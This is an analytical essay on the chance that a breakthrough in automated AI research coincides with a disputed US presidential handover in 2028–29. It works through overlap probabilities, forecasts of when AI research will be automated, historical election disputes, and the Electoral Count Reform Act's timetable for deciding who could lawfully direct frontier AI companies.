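# Contested elections and political crises that coincide with major AI advances

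## Why the date of an election could matter for control of AI

Countries sometimes go for weeks without knowing who lawfully leads them, because a close count goes to court, a defeated president refuses to leave office, or a leader falls ill. A major advance in AI could come during such a crisis, and someone would have to decide what to do with it before it was clear who was lawfully in charge. The United States matters most because most leading AI companies are headquartered there. Its next presidential handover falls on 20 January 2029.

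In one hypothetical case, Americans vote on 7 November 2028. On 12 December, courts are still deciding the results in two states, and both candidates say they have won. That day, a company in California finds that its models can do all of its AI research without human help. The models choose the experiments, write and run the code, and use the results to train a better model. The company's managers expect more progress in the next few months than in the past two years. They must decide whether to let the work run, how to protect it from theft, who may use the new models, and whom in government to tell. The outgoing president stays in office until noon on 20 January. If the courts have not finished by then, two people might each send the company orders as president.

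Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). METR, an independent evaluator, later estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI had sped up the company's own work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). But the top level of automation on Anthropic's chart of its progress still stood at 0%, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in a note on the chart. He takes that level to mean full autonomy on single tasks, which falls well short of an AI that builds its own successor.

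An AI milestone is a dated jump in what AI can do, such as the full automation of AI research on 12 December. A takeoff is a period of months or years in which AI that does AI research makes AI improve much faster than before. A milestone may not lead to a takeoff. Narayanan argues that a company can hand tasks to AI without automating them, automate the tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, is further off still.

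The transition window is the time between an election and the day the winner takes office, 74 days in 2028–29. The timing offset is the number of days by which a milestone comes before or after the transfer of power. In the invented case, the milestone comes 39 days before. If takeoff lasts months, it begins under one president and continues under another, or while the presidency is disputed.

### What there is to control

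A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, together with the computing power to run it at scale. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a copy works as well as the original. A few machines might be enough to serve a few users, but doing the work of thousands of researchers takes data centres full of chips, which often belong to a different company from the one that trained the model. The system also depends on staff who keep it running, hold the passwords and know how to retrain it, and these staff can resign.

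Access rights, which determine who may use a model and with which safeguards switched on, already matter. Gardels writes in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that only a handful of trusted companies and governments could use Anthropic's Mythos in the summer of 2026 because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials limiting frontier access to trusted partners and moving AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

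Controlling a frontier AI system means being able to decide what work it does and for whom, and being able to stop it. One party may have the legal authority to do this while another has the practical means. A court could award the model's weights to someone whom no engineer will help. A president who doesn't hold the weights can still pressure a company through its contracts. Anthropic faced threats of losing all its defence contracts after it disputed the Pentagon's terms of use. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* uses this case to argue that the government would react far more severely if a company tried to move abroad. On 12 December 2028 the California company has the practical means, but it is unclear whose instructions it would have to follow.

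### Four kinds of political crisis

A contested succession is a situation in which officials, courts or large parts of the public disagree about who lawfully holds the highest office. It may produce rival claimants, two people or bodies that each claim lawful authority over the same government. Political crises reach that point by different routes, and some never reach it:

- In a disputed count, everyone agrees that the election should decide, and they disagree about what it decided. The argument over Florida in 2000 ran from 7 November until a Supreme Court ruling on 12 December. Such a dispute has a timetable, and both sides usually expect a court or a legislature to end it.
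- An incumbent who will not leave may have lost clearly. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia conceded defeat in December 2016, took the concession back a week later, and left the country only in January, after troops from neighbouring states had crossed the border. The person with the weaker claim in law starts with the office, its staff and its command over the armed forces.
- The death or incapacity of a leader can come on any day of the year. Death usually leaves little doubt, since the law names a successor. Incapacity can leave a lot. Woodrow Wilson's stroke in October 1919 disabled the president for months while the people around him hid how bad it was.
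- Mass unrest may leave no doubt about who holds office and a good deal of doubt about whether anyone will carry out that person's orders. In July 2022 crowds occupied the Sri Lankan president's residence, and Gotabaya Rajapaksa fled the country and resigned.

Political crises can overlap, as when a disputed vote count leads to street protests. For control of AI, they differ in their timing and in who holds power. Only disputed counts and refusals to leave office cluster around elections, so planners can anticipate them. Unrest seems to be the crisis that AI is most likely to cause, for instance through sudden job losses.

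### Variables and background assumptions

Much thinking about advanced AI takes the form of scenarios, detailed stories about how the next years might go. A scenario variable is a factor that the authors deliberately vary to see how the outcome changes. A background assumption stays the same in every version, and often nobody remarks on it. Scenario authors might write one ending in which a company slows down and another in which it races ahead, while the same undisputed president sits in the White House in both. The company's choice is then a variable and the presidency an assumption. (Whether well-known scenarios such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* work in this way is a matter for a later section.)

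In May 2026, Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* told company executives to expect bitter primaries, a very close presidential election and far more capable AI at the same time. It listed China, an energy crunch, a new war and a climate shock as "wildcards" that could upset the analysis. It did not list a disputed election result, although a very close election is the kind that produces one.

One way to test whether the succession matters is to keep the AI milestone on 12 December and vary only the politics. The loser could concede on election night, the courts could settle the dispute in December, or the dispute could last past 20 January. If the weights, the users and the pace of research end up much the same in all three cases, the succession matters little. People who write about AI disagree about whether they would.

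### Whether it matters who holds office

The case for focusing on the presidency is that one person in that office could do a lot. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post on a forum for people worried about AI, Herd (2026) advises readers to "elect a next president who shares these concerns, from either party." Herd argues that a president who was sincerely cautious about AI could easily slow development and force safety measures on companies, and that slower development would improve the odds of a good outcome. Americans already dislike AI, even before any clear loss of jobs, so Herd expects caution about it to feature in the next campaign. Since almost every candidate will sound cautious by the general election, Herd thinks the real choice will come in the primaries.

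Herd compares governments' limited action on AI so far to January 2020, when it was easy to despair of any action on COVID. Opinion moved suddenly once the danger was plain. Herd adds that when Mythos's hacking abilities gave the first sign of real trouble, the government "acted immediately and strongly, if capriciously". A president would not need to wait for Congress, because the executive branch has many means of its own. In an earlier piece, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd imagines how quietly government action might start, with a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory and unofficially asking to follow its progress.

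In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reaches a similar conclusion by looking at voters. McGuire argues that AI policy will be the most important issue of 2028 because the best models double in capability about every four months and will be 250 times more capable by the election. That is eight doublings, or 32 months of unbroken growth, and it is hard to say what "250 times more capable" would mean in an office or on a battlefield. McGuire's political argument does not depend on the figure. It is that near-zero federal regulation cannot survive the disruption, and that the longer Washington waits, the more likely it is to legislate in haste during a crisis. Whoever is president then would shape the response.

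*2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* (2025) gave an older version of this idea, calling either the 2024 or the 2028 presidential election "probably the most important election in human history", depending on whether the decisive advance comes before or after 20 January 2029. A disputed handover is then about the worst time for that advance to arrive, because the power that Herd counts on exists but nobody can be sure who is entitled to use it.

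Others expect companies to make the important choices before politicians react. On 12 December the company alone knows what its models can do, and it can let the research run for weeks before a court, a committee or a president understands the news. Companies already make such choices. The leading American laboratories held back their most advanced models in 2026 for fear of misuse, and McGuire stresses that the decision was purely voluntary. Even the president's June 2026 order on AI worked largely through what Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls coordinated, voluntary self-regulation.

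Some of the people who most want AI development to stop address the companies too. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving calling for a halt that would start "unilaterally with Anthropic and/or OpenAI". It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, complaining that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing down but did not seem willing to do it alone.

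That complaint points to a weakness in the case for company power. A company that could stop by itself may feel unable to while its rivals carry on, whereas a government can bind all of them at once. In September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Hashim and colleagues reported that President Trump rejected the call and spoke of a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, Vice President Vance thought the companies' wish for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse" because heavy rules could shut out smaller competitors. A different president might have accepted the companies' proposal, so the episode supports Herd on how much the officeholder matters. It also shows that research continues in the meantime on terms the companies set.

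Politicians have sometimes acted quickly. In 2026 the administration intervened in Anthropic's release of its Fable model. Nonzero's *Trump's time-release AI power grab* took this as a reason to look for ways to control AI without giving undue power to either presidents or big AI companies. Herd grants that government control could concentrate power, but answers that this makes a trustworthy government even more necessary. That answer doesn't help much if two people claim to lead the government.

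A calmer view is that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary politics to cope. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that a capability changes little until people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganised their work, and that people can do these things only so fast. In a 2025 interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its stronger reasoning models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the same claim about much stronger systems, arguing that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities does.

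The best evidence comes from software. Many firms now have AI write nearly all of their code, but Narayanan reports that they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. A year earlier, people had expected that much AI coding to make engineers obsolete and output explode. Outside the industry, AI can be easy to miss. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls it "still a rounding error in everyday life". On this view, the California company's announcement makes headlines in December, but on 20 January a court or a new president could still deal with almost anything that has changed.

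The central issue is recursive self-improvement, on which Narayanan's position has changed. In the 2025 interview, Narayanan said it would follow the usual slow pattern. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, with recursive self-improvement as the example. The note on Anthropic's chart goes a little further, arguing that human bottlenecks keep people in charge of AI and that a fully closed loop could end that control, which makes the loop a good target for regulation. The invented case is set at the edge of that exception. A further difficulty concerns control more than jobs. Slow adoption protects society from upheaval, but a small group could use a frontier system for hacking or planning without waiting for everyone else to adopt it.

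### The "AI election" and the voters

In 2024 the phrase "AI election" referred to deepfakes and automated misinformation, and Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear evidence that these had affected the result. By March 2026 GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* was describing AI as an issue in its own right that affected prices, jobs and political power. Gardels wrote that summer that 2028 was shaping up to be the first "AI election". On 30 October Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally voters. The day after the midterms, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called AI the "number-one issue" of 2028 in *Special Edition*. By December the newsletter *Transformer* was running a series titled "2028: The AI Election".

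Several of these writers have a stake in the answer. So does the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies and also called the 2026 vote the AI election. Its *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising on holding technology companies to account, after finding only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns test their messages before they pay to air them, so the increase is good evidence of what campaigns believed, but weaker evidence of why people voted as they did.

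*Transformer* was sceptical on the eve of the midterms. Hashim and colleagues cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which AI and data centres came joint nineteenth among the issues voters named as most important. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported a similar post-election finding from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cited a poll in which most voters said AI had weighed heavily in their choice, though much of the gap comes from what the polls asked.

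| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Hashim and colleagues | The single most important issue for the vote, free choice | AI or data centres under 0.5%; the economy 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Hashim and colleagues | The most important problem facing the country | AI 3% |
| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove the vote | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Poll in Hiscott and Hendrycks | How much AI and data centres counted in the vote for Congress | 56% said a crucial or major factor |
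| Polling that Lehane had seen | Whether AI would be important to the choice | 65% said yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Stokel-Walker | How important it was to limit the building of data centres | 42% said very important or the most important issue |

When voters can choose only one issue, hardly any choose AI. When they can call several issues important, around half include AI, though in the poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite they rated corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war higher. The first kind of question is a better guide to what decides a vote, while the second better shows what voters would accept from a president who acted. Local ballots fit that reading. The side against development won 40 of 41 contests over data centres, and Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

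The low ranking still counts against the more confident claims about 2028. One commenter on Herd's post argued that AI would not decide a substantial number of primary votes, since a third of voters put the economy first and AI was not "on the scoreboard". Herd accepted much of this but replied that if AI keeps advancing, it could become important enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. A low ranking does not rule this out, since immigration was the top issue for only 7%. Another commenter thought that voters might not matter much, because a president who came to see AI as a threat to their own family would act regardless of the polls.

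The voters' reasons make little difference to the California company, because the winner in 2028 will take over the executive branch's powers over AI companies even if the whole campaign is about prices. Axios expects a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states to decide the presidency again, and margins that small can lead to court challenges over the count.

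## How likely an AI milestone is to coincide with a disputed handover

The next American transition window runs from 7 November 2028 to 20 January 2029, and nobody can predict the timing of an AI milestone that precisely. The chance that one coincides with a disputed handover depends on when a burst of AI progress begins, how long it lasts, and how often American elections end in a dispute over the result.

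The timing offset is the number of days from 20 January, with earlier days negative. Days before −74 fall in the campaign, when voters and candidates can still react to the news and nobody doubts who is president. The counting period runs from −74 to −14, when Congress tallies the electoral votes. Voting is over by then, and any dispute about who won is most intense. Two weeks of the transition window remain after the tally, which leaves little time to resolve a dispute that has outlasted it. The period after day 0 covers the first months in office, when a new president has few appointees in place and may still face an opponent who rejects the result.

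The hypothetical milestone of 12 December, 39 days before the inauguration, falls in the count. A year-long takeoff starting that day would run through the rest of the window and most of the new president's first year.

### The calendar to 2030

Several other countries that matter for AI or for chips choose leaders before 2030, and their handovers differ a good deal in length.

| Country | Next national decision | Gap before the winner takes over | Place in AI |
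|---|---|---|---|
| France | Presidential election, spring 2027 | Usually under three weeks | Home of Mistral |
| China | Communist Party congress, autumn 2027 | About a day | Main rival to the American laboratories |
| Taiwan | Presidential election, January 2028 | About four months, to 20 May | Makes most of the world's advanced chips |
| South Korea | Parliament, April 2028; president, spring 2030 | About two months for a president | Makes most of the memory that AI chips need |
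| United States | Presidential election, 7 November 2028 | 74 days | Home of most leading AI companies |
| United Kingdom | General election, by August 2029 | Usually a day | Home of Google DeepMind |

Taiwan's window is longer than the American one and opens earlier, so a one-year takeoff that began on almost any day of 2027 would still be under way when Taiwan's window opened. Taiwan had a disputed result in 2004, when the opposition candidate, Lien Chan, lost by fewer than 30,000 votes the day after a gunman shot and wounded the president. Lien went to court for a recount, which upheld the result.

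China holds no competitive vote, but the party congress matters because Xi Jinping will be 74 and has named no successor. A struggle over the succession could start at any time. Election dates can also change. South Korea was not due to elect a president until March 2027, but after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament impeached him and the country voted in June 2025.

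### The overlap formula

The transition window takes up 74 of the 1,461 days in a four-year presidential term. If an AI milestone happens on a single day, and every day of the term is equally likely, the chance that it falls in the window is about 5%.

A takeoff lasts longer than a day, which changes the result a lot. If it lasts *d* days, it touches a window of *w* days whenever it starts inside the window or up to *d* days before the window opens. That makes *w* + *d* suitable starting days in a cycle of *T* days:

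Probability of overlap = (*w* + *d*) / *T*

For a one-year takeoff, the probability of an overlap is (74 + 365)/1461, or about 30%. Most of this comes from the length of the takeoff, so cutting the window from 74 days to 35, the length of the Florida dispute in 2000, lowers the probability only to 27%. The formula counts even a single shared day as an overlap. Requiring at least *m* shared days changes the numerator to *w* + *d* − 2*m*, which gives 26% for 30 days.

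Giving every day of the term the same chance is a way of admitting that nobody knows the year. Suppose instead that the takeoff is equally likely to start on any of the 731 days of 2028 and 2029. A one-year takeoff then overlaps the window if it starts between 1 January 2028 and 20 January 2029. That is 386 days out of 731, or about 53%. (The formula's 439 suitable days do not all count here, because the earliest of them fall in 2027.)

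The same method gives very different results for different starting years:

| Start equally likely on any day of | Single-day milestone | Six-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A four-year term | 5% | 18% | 30% | 55% |
| 2027 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 2028 | 15% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 2029 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028–29 | 10% | 35% | 53% | 53% |

An AI takeoff that starts in 2028 is the most likely to overlap with that year's election. If it starts in 2027, the overlap depends almost entirely on its speed, since a six-month takeoff would end before the election and a two-year takeoff would certainly still be under way.

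The table's percentages cover only the chance that AI research is advancing rapidly during the window itself, so a zero can mislead. If AI progress surges through 2027 and levels off by the summer of 2028, the takeoff falls outside the window, but the two sides in December would still be disputing control of a far more capable frontier system than any that exists now.

### When forecasters expect the milestone

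In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, about three weeks before the January 2029 inauguration. He thought it equally likely to happen before or after that date, so he was not predicting a takeoff at New Year. In the same interview Rodriguez spoke of a decision that a president would face "in 2028 or 2029". The timing could determine whether that decision falls to the sitting president or their successor.

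By November that forecast was out of date because the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

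All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their various methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, a timing offset of about −700 to −200 days. On those dates the milestone would come before or during the campaign, and the takeoff that followed would overlap with the vote count only if it lasted long enough.

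Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a mere doubling of the overall pace of AI progress alarmed people. An AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Doubling the pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

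The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed the finding and then came to doubt how much of it was due to AI. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and that could explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. Tadepalli also thinks the staff's figures are too high, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

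Tadepalli's other main argument is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that is good at everything else, since data from other fields could be scarce. This is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research, where a takeoff would start, will be automated that year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives an estimate between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising "but not shocking" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

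Other forecasts are much later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and predates the autumn's evidence. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, told Robert Wiblin that his median forecast for "transformative" AI was 2038. Such AI would at least double the pace of science and be capable of taking over the world. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of prediction, when AI would beat nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

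| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | Over 99% automation of AI research | Late 2032 |
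| Ord, in Wiblin | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2050 partly because they refer to different milestones, and the later ones are for AI that must do far more than AI research. But people also disagree about how soon AI will speed up research. In a survey that METR (2025) reported, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

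Forecasters who expect slower AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. A model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

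For 2025, however, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores will lead to. Taken together, the evidence is a reason to give 2027 and 2028 substantial weight, but not to treat either as settled.

### How often American elections end in dispute

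The United States held 60 presidential elections from 1788 to 2024, and three led to a serious dispute over who had won. In 1876 three southern states sent rival sets of returns, and Congress settled the matter two days before the inauguration. In 2000 the two campaigns fought over Florida in court. After the 2020 election Donald Trump, the sitting president, refused to concede, the courts rejected dozens of lawsuits, and a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes.

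Three in 60 elections is 5%, but two of the three are among the seven elections since 2000, which makes the recent rate 29%. The recent count rises to four in seven if it includes every election after which members of the losing party objected to electoral votes in Congress, as Democrats did in 2001, 2005 and 2017 and Republicans did in 2021. Most of those objections were brief protests after the loser had conceded, so they are a poor guide to disputes that would leave a company unsure whose orders to follow.

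None of the 60 American presidential elections has left two people claiming the presidency after inauguration day. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary case of each outcome and gives 1/62, or 1.6%, per election. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, and few people would say that American politics has stayed the same since 2000.

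The losing side mostly accepted the results of the November 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted a report in *Wired* that people who had claimed for months that the vote would be rigged appeared to be accepting "crushing defeats". One Senate race, in Alaska, was unresolved the next morning because the count was unfinished, not because the result was disputed.

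President Trump went back and forth on whether to accept the midterm results, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). The day after the vote, an Arizona county official told fellow Republicans that claims of election fraud needed to stop. This is some evidence that not every American election now ends in a dispute. It is weak evidence about 2028, because large defeats are hard to contest and a midterm decides hundreds of seats rather than a single office.

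Presidents can also leave office early. Since 1789, eight have died in office and one has resigned, about one every 26 years, so the chance of such a handover during a one-year takeoff is roughly 4%. Nearly all of these handovers were undisputed, so they add little to the overall chance of a disputed one.

### Multiplying the two

If the takeoff and the dispute are unrelated in timing, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities. The table assumes a one-year takeoff and uses the two historical dispute rates, 5% for all elections and 29% for those since 2000.

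| View of when takeoff starts | Overlap with the 2028–29 window | With a dispute, at 5% | With a dispute, at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any day of a four-year term | 30% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Any day of 2028–29 | 53% | 3% | 15% |
| Close to Mowshowitz's | 47% | 2% | 13% |
| Sceptical | 6% | 0.3% | 2% |

The last two rows are illustrations that rely partly on guesswork. The third row uses numbers chosen to fit Mowshowitz's words: a 40% chance of takeoff starting in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Its overlap rises to about 80% if takeoff lasts two years. The sceptical row uses a 5% chance for each of those years.

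For anyone who thinks AI research could well be automated by the end of 2028, the chance of a serious dispute during takeoff is therefore between one in 50 and one in seven. A dispute that also lasts past 20 January is much less likely. Its chance is 1.6% by Laplace's rule, and multiplying that by even the 53% overlap gives less than 1%.

The sceptic's low figure applies only to the 2029 handover. If takeoff comes in the 2030s, in a year nobody can predict, the chance that a one-year takeoff overlaps with a presidential handover is again about 30%.

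### Whether the two events are independent

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes the events are independent, which is probably wrong, but the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one. If a takeoff has a 50% chance of overlapping with the handover and a dispute has a 20% chance, independence gives 10% for both, and the true figure can't exceed 20%. With a weaker link, a dispute might be three times as likely if a takeoff is under way, say 30% rather than 10%. The chance of both would then be 15%.

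Job loss is the most obvious common cause. If AI replaces many office workers before the election, both parties face angrier voters, and the losing side may feel it has more at stake. The 2026 polls give this little support so far, since hardly anyone named AI as the main reason for their vote. The link through jobs is also weaker if takeoff is fast, because job losses might not have time to spread before the election. Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate, and told Wiblin that it might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. Research could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies throughout the autumn of 2028 while most people's work stayed much the same.

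People also choose some of the dates. A company decides when to start a large training run and when to announce the results, and an incumbent may want certain things done before leaving office. Announcements can follow a timetable unrelated to research. Cotra noted that Anthropic disclosed in the papers for its stock-market listing, during the week of the midterms, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If that is right, the public learned of the milestone some time after it happened, on a date set by the listing.

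Deliberately delaying AI development could make a takeoff coincide with a handover. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said in August 2026 that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies delayed a 2027 takeoff by about a year, it would begin in 2028, and the chance of overlap for a one-year takeoff would rise from 15% to 100%. A longer pause would move it past January 2029. The end date of a pause could therefore matter, though this is not an argument against slowing down, which has other purposes.

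Finally, AI could help to cause the dispute. Campaigns can use it to persuade voters, and anyone can use it to forge a recording of an official destroying ballots. Models that are very good at breaking into software make claims of hacked voter rolls easier to believe, whether or not they are true. However, the fears about deepfakes in 2024 mostly did not come true, and election officials can also use AI to check records and answer rumours quickly. If better AI raises the risk, it probably does so more by weakening trust in a close result than by changing many votes. These tools don't depend on an AI takeoff, so if they make disputes more common in every election, the 5% estimate is too low for 2028 whatever happens in AI research.

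### Whether uncertain timelines make this useless

The forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, so they are arguably too spread out to be useful for judging a 74-day window. Forecasters also revise their dates by far more than 74 days at a time. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave that milestone only a 60% chance by January 2030, because he thought the model's 70% was too confident. In November both expected the harder milestone, a superhuman researcher, in 2027.

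The objection does rule out planning for a milestone in a particular week or quarter, but it doesn't make the coincidence unlikely. The 30% estimate for a one-year takeoff assumes that nobody knows when in the presidential cycle takeoff will start. A forecaster who puts the chance well below 30% has to be confident that takeoff will miss the window, and someone who thinks timelines are too uncertain to use can't be.

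People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive draw similar practical conclusions. Ord told Wiblin that it could come under the present American administration but probably won't, and that governments should hedge against an early arrival without betting everything on it. Mowshowitz, who expects it much sooner, rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 deadline would allow, as well as plans that depend on something decisive happening that year. A rule about whose orders an AI company should follow during a disputed handover fits both views, because it would be as useful in January 2033 as in January 2029.

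The objection is stronger when applied to the elections. Going from no view of the year to certainty that takeoff will begin in 2028 or 2029 raises the overlap from 30% to 53%, less than double. Switching from the long record of disputes to the record since 2000 multiplies the answer by almost six, and that choice depends on only three disputed elections in more than two centuries.

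## Who could lawfully direct frontier AI while the presidency is disputed

American law usually makes clear who is president, even when the election is disputed. The outgoing president keeps the office until noon on 20 January 2029, regardless of the vote or any pending lawsuits. After that someone else holds it, and the law provides a long list of substitutes in case nobody has won. Serious doubt arises only if two people read those rules differently. Whoever is president can do to an AI company only what a statute or contract allows, and none of the main powers is a straightforward right to take a model or stop research on it.

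### From the vote to the count

Voters choose electors, and the electors choose the president. After the storming of the Capitol in 2021, Congress rewrote the procedure in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which now makes up much of the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2023). Together with the Constitution and the law on transitions, it gives these dates for the next election:

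| Date | What happens | Days from the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2028 | Voters choose the electors | −74 |
| 12 November | Both candidates qualify for transition support if neither has conceded | −69 |
| 13 December | Last day for states to certify their electors | −38 |
| 19 December | Electors vote in their own states | −32 |
| 3 January 2029 | The new Congress takes office | −17 |
| 6 January | Congress counts the electoral votes | −14 |
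| 20 January, noon | The president's term ends | 0 |

Each state's governor certifies its electors, unless state law gave the job to another official before election day. Congress must accept that certificate as conclusive. If a court orders a different one before the electors meet, the court's version replaces it. A summary from the office of Senator Collins, the Maine Republican who helped negotiate the law, describes this as a way to stop several officials in one state from sending Congress competing lists, as happened in 1876.

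If a governor refuses to certify the winner, or certifies the loser, the aggrieved candidate can go to a special federal court of two appeals judges and one trial judge, and from there straight to the Supreme Court. According to Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, earlier law gave federal courts no explicit role in such disputes. The timetable is meant to produce a final order by 18 December, the day before the electors vote. In the invented case, where courts are still deciding the results in two states on 12 December, the states have one day left to certify and the judges have six days to rule. That is tight but possible, since in 2000 the Supreme Court halted the Florida recount on 9 December and ruled three days later.

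A candidate normally needs 270 of 538 electoral votes. If a state certifies no electors, its votes drop out of the total. If that state has ten electors, the total falls to 528 and the majority to 265, so a candidate with 266 votes would win.

The newly elected Congress counts the electoral votes. The vice president, who may well be a candidate, presides but has no power to accept or reject votes. An objection needs signatures from a fifth of each chamber (20 senators and 87 representatives if every seat is filled), where one member of each used to be enough. In 2021 only eight senators voted for any objection. The only permitted grounds are that a state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector did not vote properly, and both chambers must agree to uphold an objection. Each chamber can debate objections to a state's votes for at most two hours, and neither may recess after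 five days, so the count should end within about a week.

Nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute, since Congress counted the electoral votes in January 2025 without objection. A party with majorities in both chambers could still reject electoral votes on flimsy grounds, and it is unclear whether a court would intervene.

### Noon on 20 January

The Twentieth Amendment ends the president's term at noon on January 20, whether or not a successor is ready. A president who stays in the White House after that has no more legal authority over an AI company than any other citizen.

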